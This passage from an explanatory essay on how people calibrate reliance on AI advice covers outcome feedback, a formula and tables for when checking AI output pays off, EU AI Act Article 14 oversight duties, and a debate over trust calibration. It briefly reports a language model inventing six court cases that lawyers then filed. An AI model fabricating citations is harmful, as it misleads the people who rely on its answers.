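Pay combined with outcome feedback has some of the best evidence for helping people tell right advice from wrong. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, it raised the sum of two rates, right advice followed and wrong advice resisted, from about 108% to 135%. This was a larger gain than any of the designs above produced, although the tasks differ too much for a strict ranking. The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, but in the experiment with coloured dots, people learned to correct an overconfident AI from feedback alone. The reanalysis of 74 papers also suggests that feedback helps, though its evidence is only correlational.

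Developers can train models to state calibrated confidence scores. These scores can bring trust closer to actual performance without feedback if they show which answers are doubtful and the user can improve on those answers.

Steyvers and Kumar suggest that people need to see the results of their own decisions to rely on the AI or not. The classic experiments on algorithm aversion let people choose only once and didn't tell them how the choice turned out. When people make many choices and see the results, they develop a more flexible sense of when to use the AI. They may lower their opinion of it when it makes errors, as they should, but they also learn that they would have done no better alone.

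People can learn something about an AI's accuracy even when nobody tells them the right answers. Steyvers and Kumar cite evidence that people judge an AI by how it answers questions whose answers they are sure they know. A nurse could test a chatbot on drugs she knows well before asking about one she doesn't. This works only if her own answers are right and the unfamiliar questions are similar enough to the familiar ones.

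### When a check is worth its cost

Every remedy that makes people check more also takes up their time. If *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss avoided by finding it and *C* the cost of the check, then checking is worthwhile when:

$$p \times d \times L > C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{d \times L}$$

An earlier example put the threshold at one error in 60 for a five-minute check that could save five hours. That assumed the check finds every error. If it finds only half, the threshold doubles to one in 30. The table applies the formula to invented but plausible cases.

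| Check | Cost | Chance of finding an error | Loss avoided | Worth it if the error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a case cited in a court filing | 3 minutes | 95% | 20 hours | 0.3% |
| Run tests on a piece of code | 10 minutes | 60% | 4 hours | 7% |
| Reread a legal argument | 30 minutes | 30% | 20 hours | 8% |
| Reread an email to a colleague | 2 minutes | 80% | 10 minutes | 25% |

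Checking an AI's citations is worthwhile even when the AI is very reliable. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a brief with six court cases that a language model had made up. A few minutes of searching would have shown that the cases didn't exist. Rereading an argument is less useful, because people often miss errors in text that reads well.

The formula also shows why discrimination is so valuable. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, half with a 1% chance of being wrong and half with a 9% chance. A check takes five minutes and finds 80% of errors, and an uncaught error wastes two hours.

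| Policy | Time spent checking | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 minutes | 600 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Check everything | 500 minutes | 120 minutes | 620 minutes |
| Check only the riskier half | 250 minutes | 168 minutes | 418 minutes |

This person would lose slightly more time if she had to check everything than if she checked nothing. Telling her which half is riskier would save her about three hours.

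The formula leaves out two drawbacks of checking everything. People who check sometimes reject a right answer. They can also become less likely to find an error as the number of checks grows, as happened when Anthropic's testers had to approve one request after another.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

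Awareness is a modest goal, since people who know that a system can fail may still follow it. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act, adopted in 2024, originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Whether Article 14 binds a system therefore depends on its type and on the outcome of that proposal. Article 14 doesn't cover most everyday use of chatbots.

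### Whether trust is the right target

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers apply trust calibration to problems it doesn't fit. They imagine a hiker at a fork in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures her head. Her trust in the tool matched its accuracy, but we learn little from that about whether she decided well.

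The argument depends on a distinction between small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, and large-world problems, where some of them are unknown or unknowable. Calibration needs a right answer to compare trust with, which large-world problems often lack. It also needs stable goals, but people often form their preferences while deciding, and an AI can change them along the way. Accepting the AI's advice is only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Benk and Sokol would rather have AI help people work out their goals and options than hand them an answer to accept or reject.

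A designer who aims for calibrated trust can reply that the hiker's trust was not calibrated. Lee and See define trust in terms of whether a system will help a person achieve her goals, and the hiker's goal was presumably to get down safely. She was right to trust the tool about distance, but she should not have let it choose her route. Good calibration includes knowing what a system is reliable about, which Lee and See call functional specificity.

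Large-world decisions also contain many small-world questions. Nobody can calculate whether a patient should have an operation that might prolong her life but leave her weaker. Whether two of her drugs interact, however, has a right answer. An AI that helped her list her options could leave one out, so she would still have to judge how much to rely on it.

Benk and Sokol accept that calibration suits well-defined problems, and they don't claim that trust is irrelevant. Their objection is most convincing as a criticism of the evidence. Estimating the beans in a jar or the carbohydrates in a meal and answering law school questions are tasks with right answers, so researchers can use them to measure over-reliance on AI. The results may be weak evidence of how people use AI to decide whether to change careers. But because such decisions have no right answer, Benk and Sokol's proposal is also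 hard to test. They would judge a decision by how well the person framed the problem and chose a strategy, and they concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.
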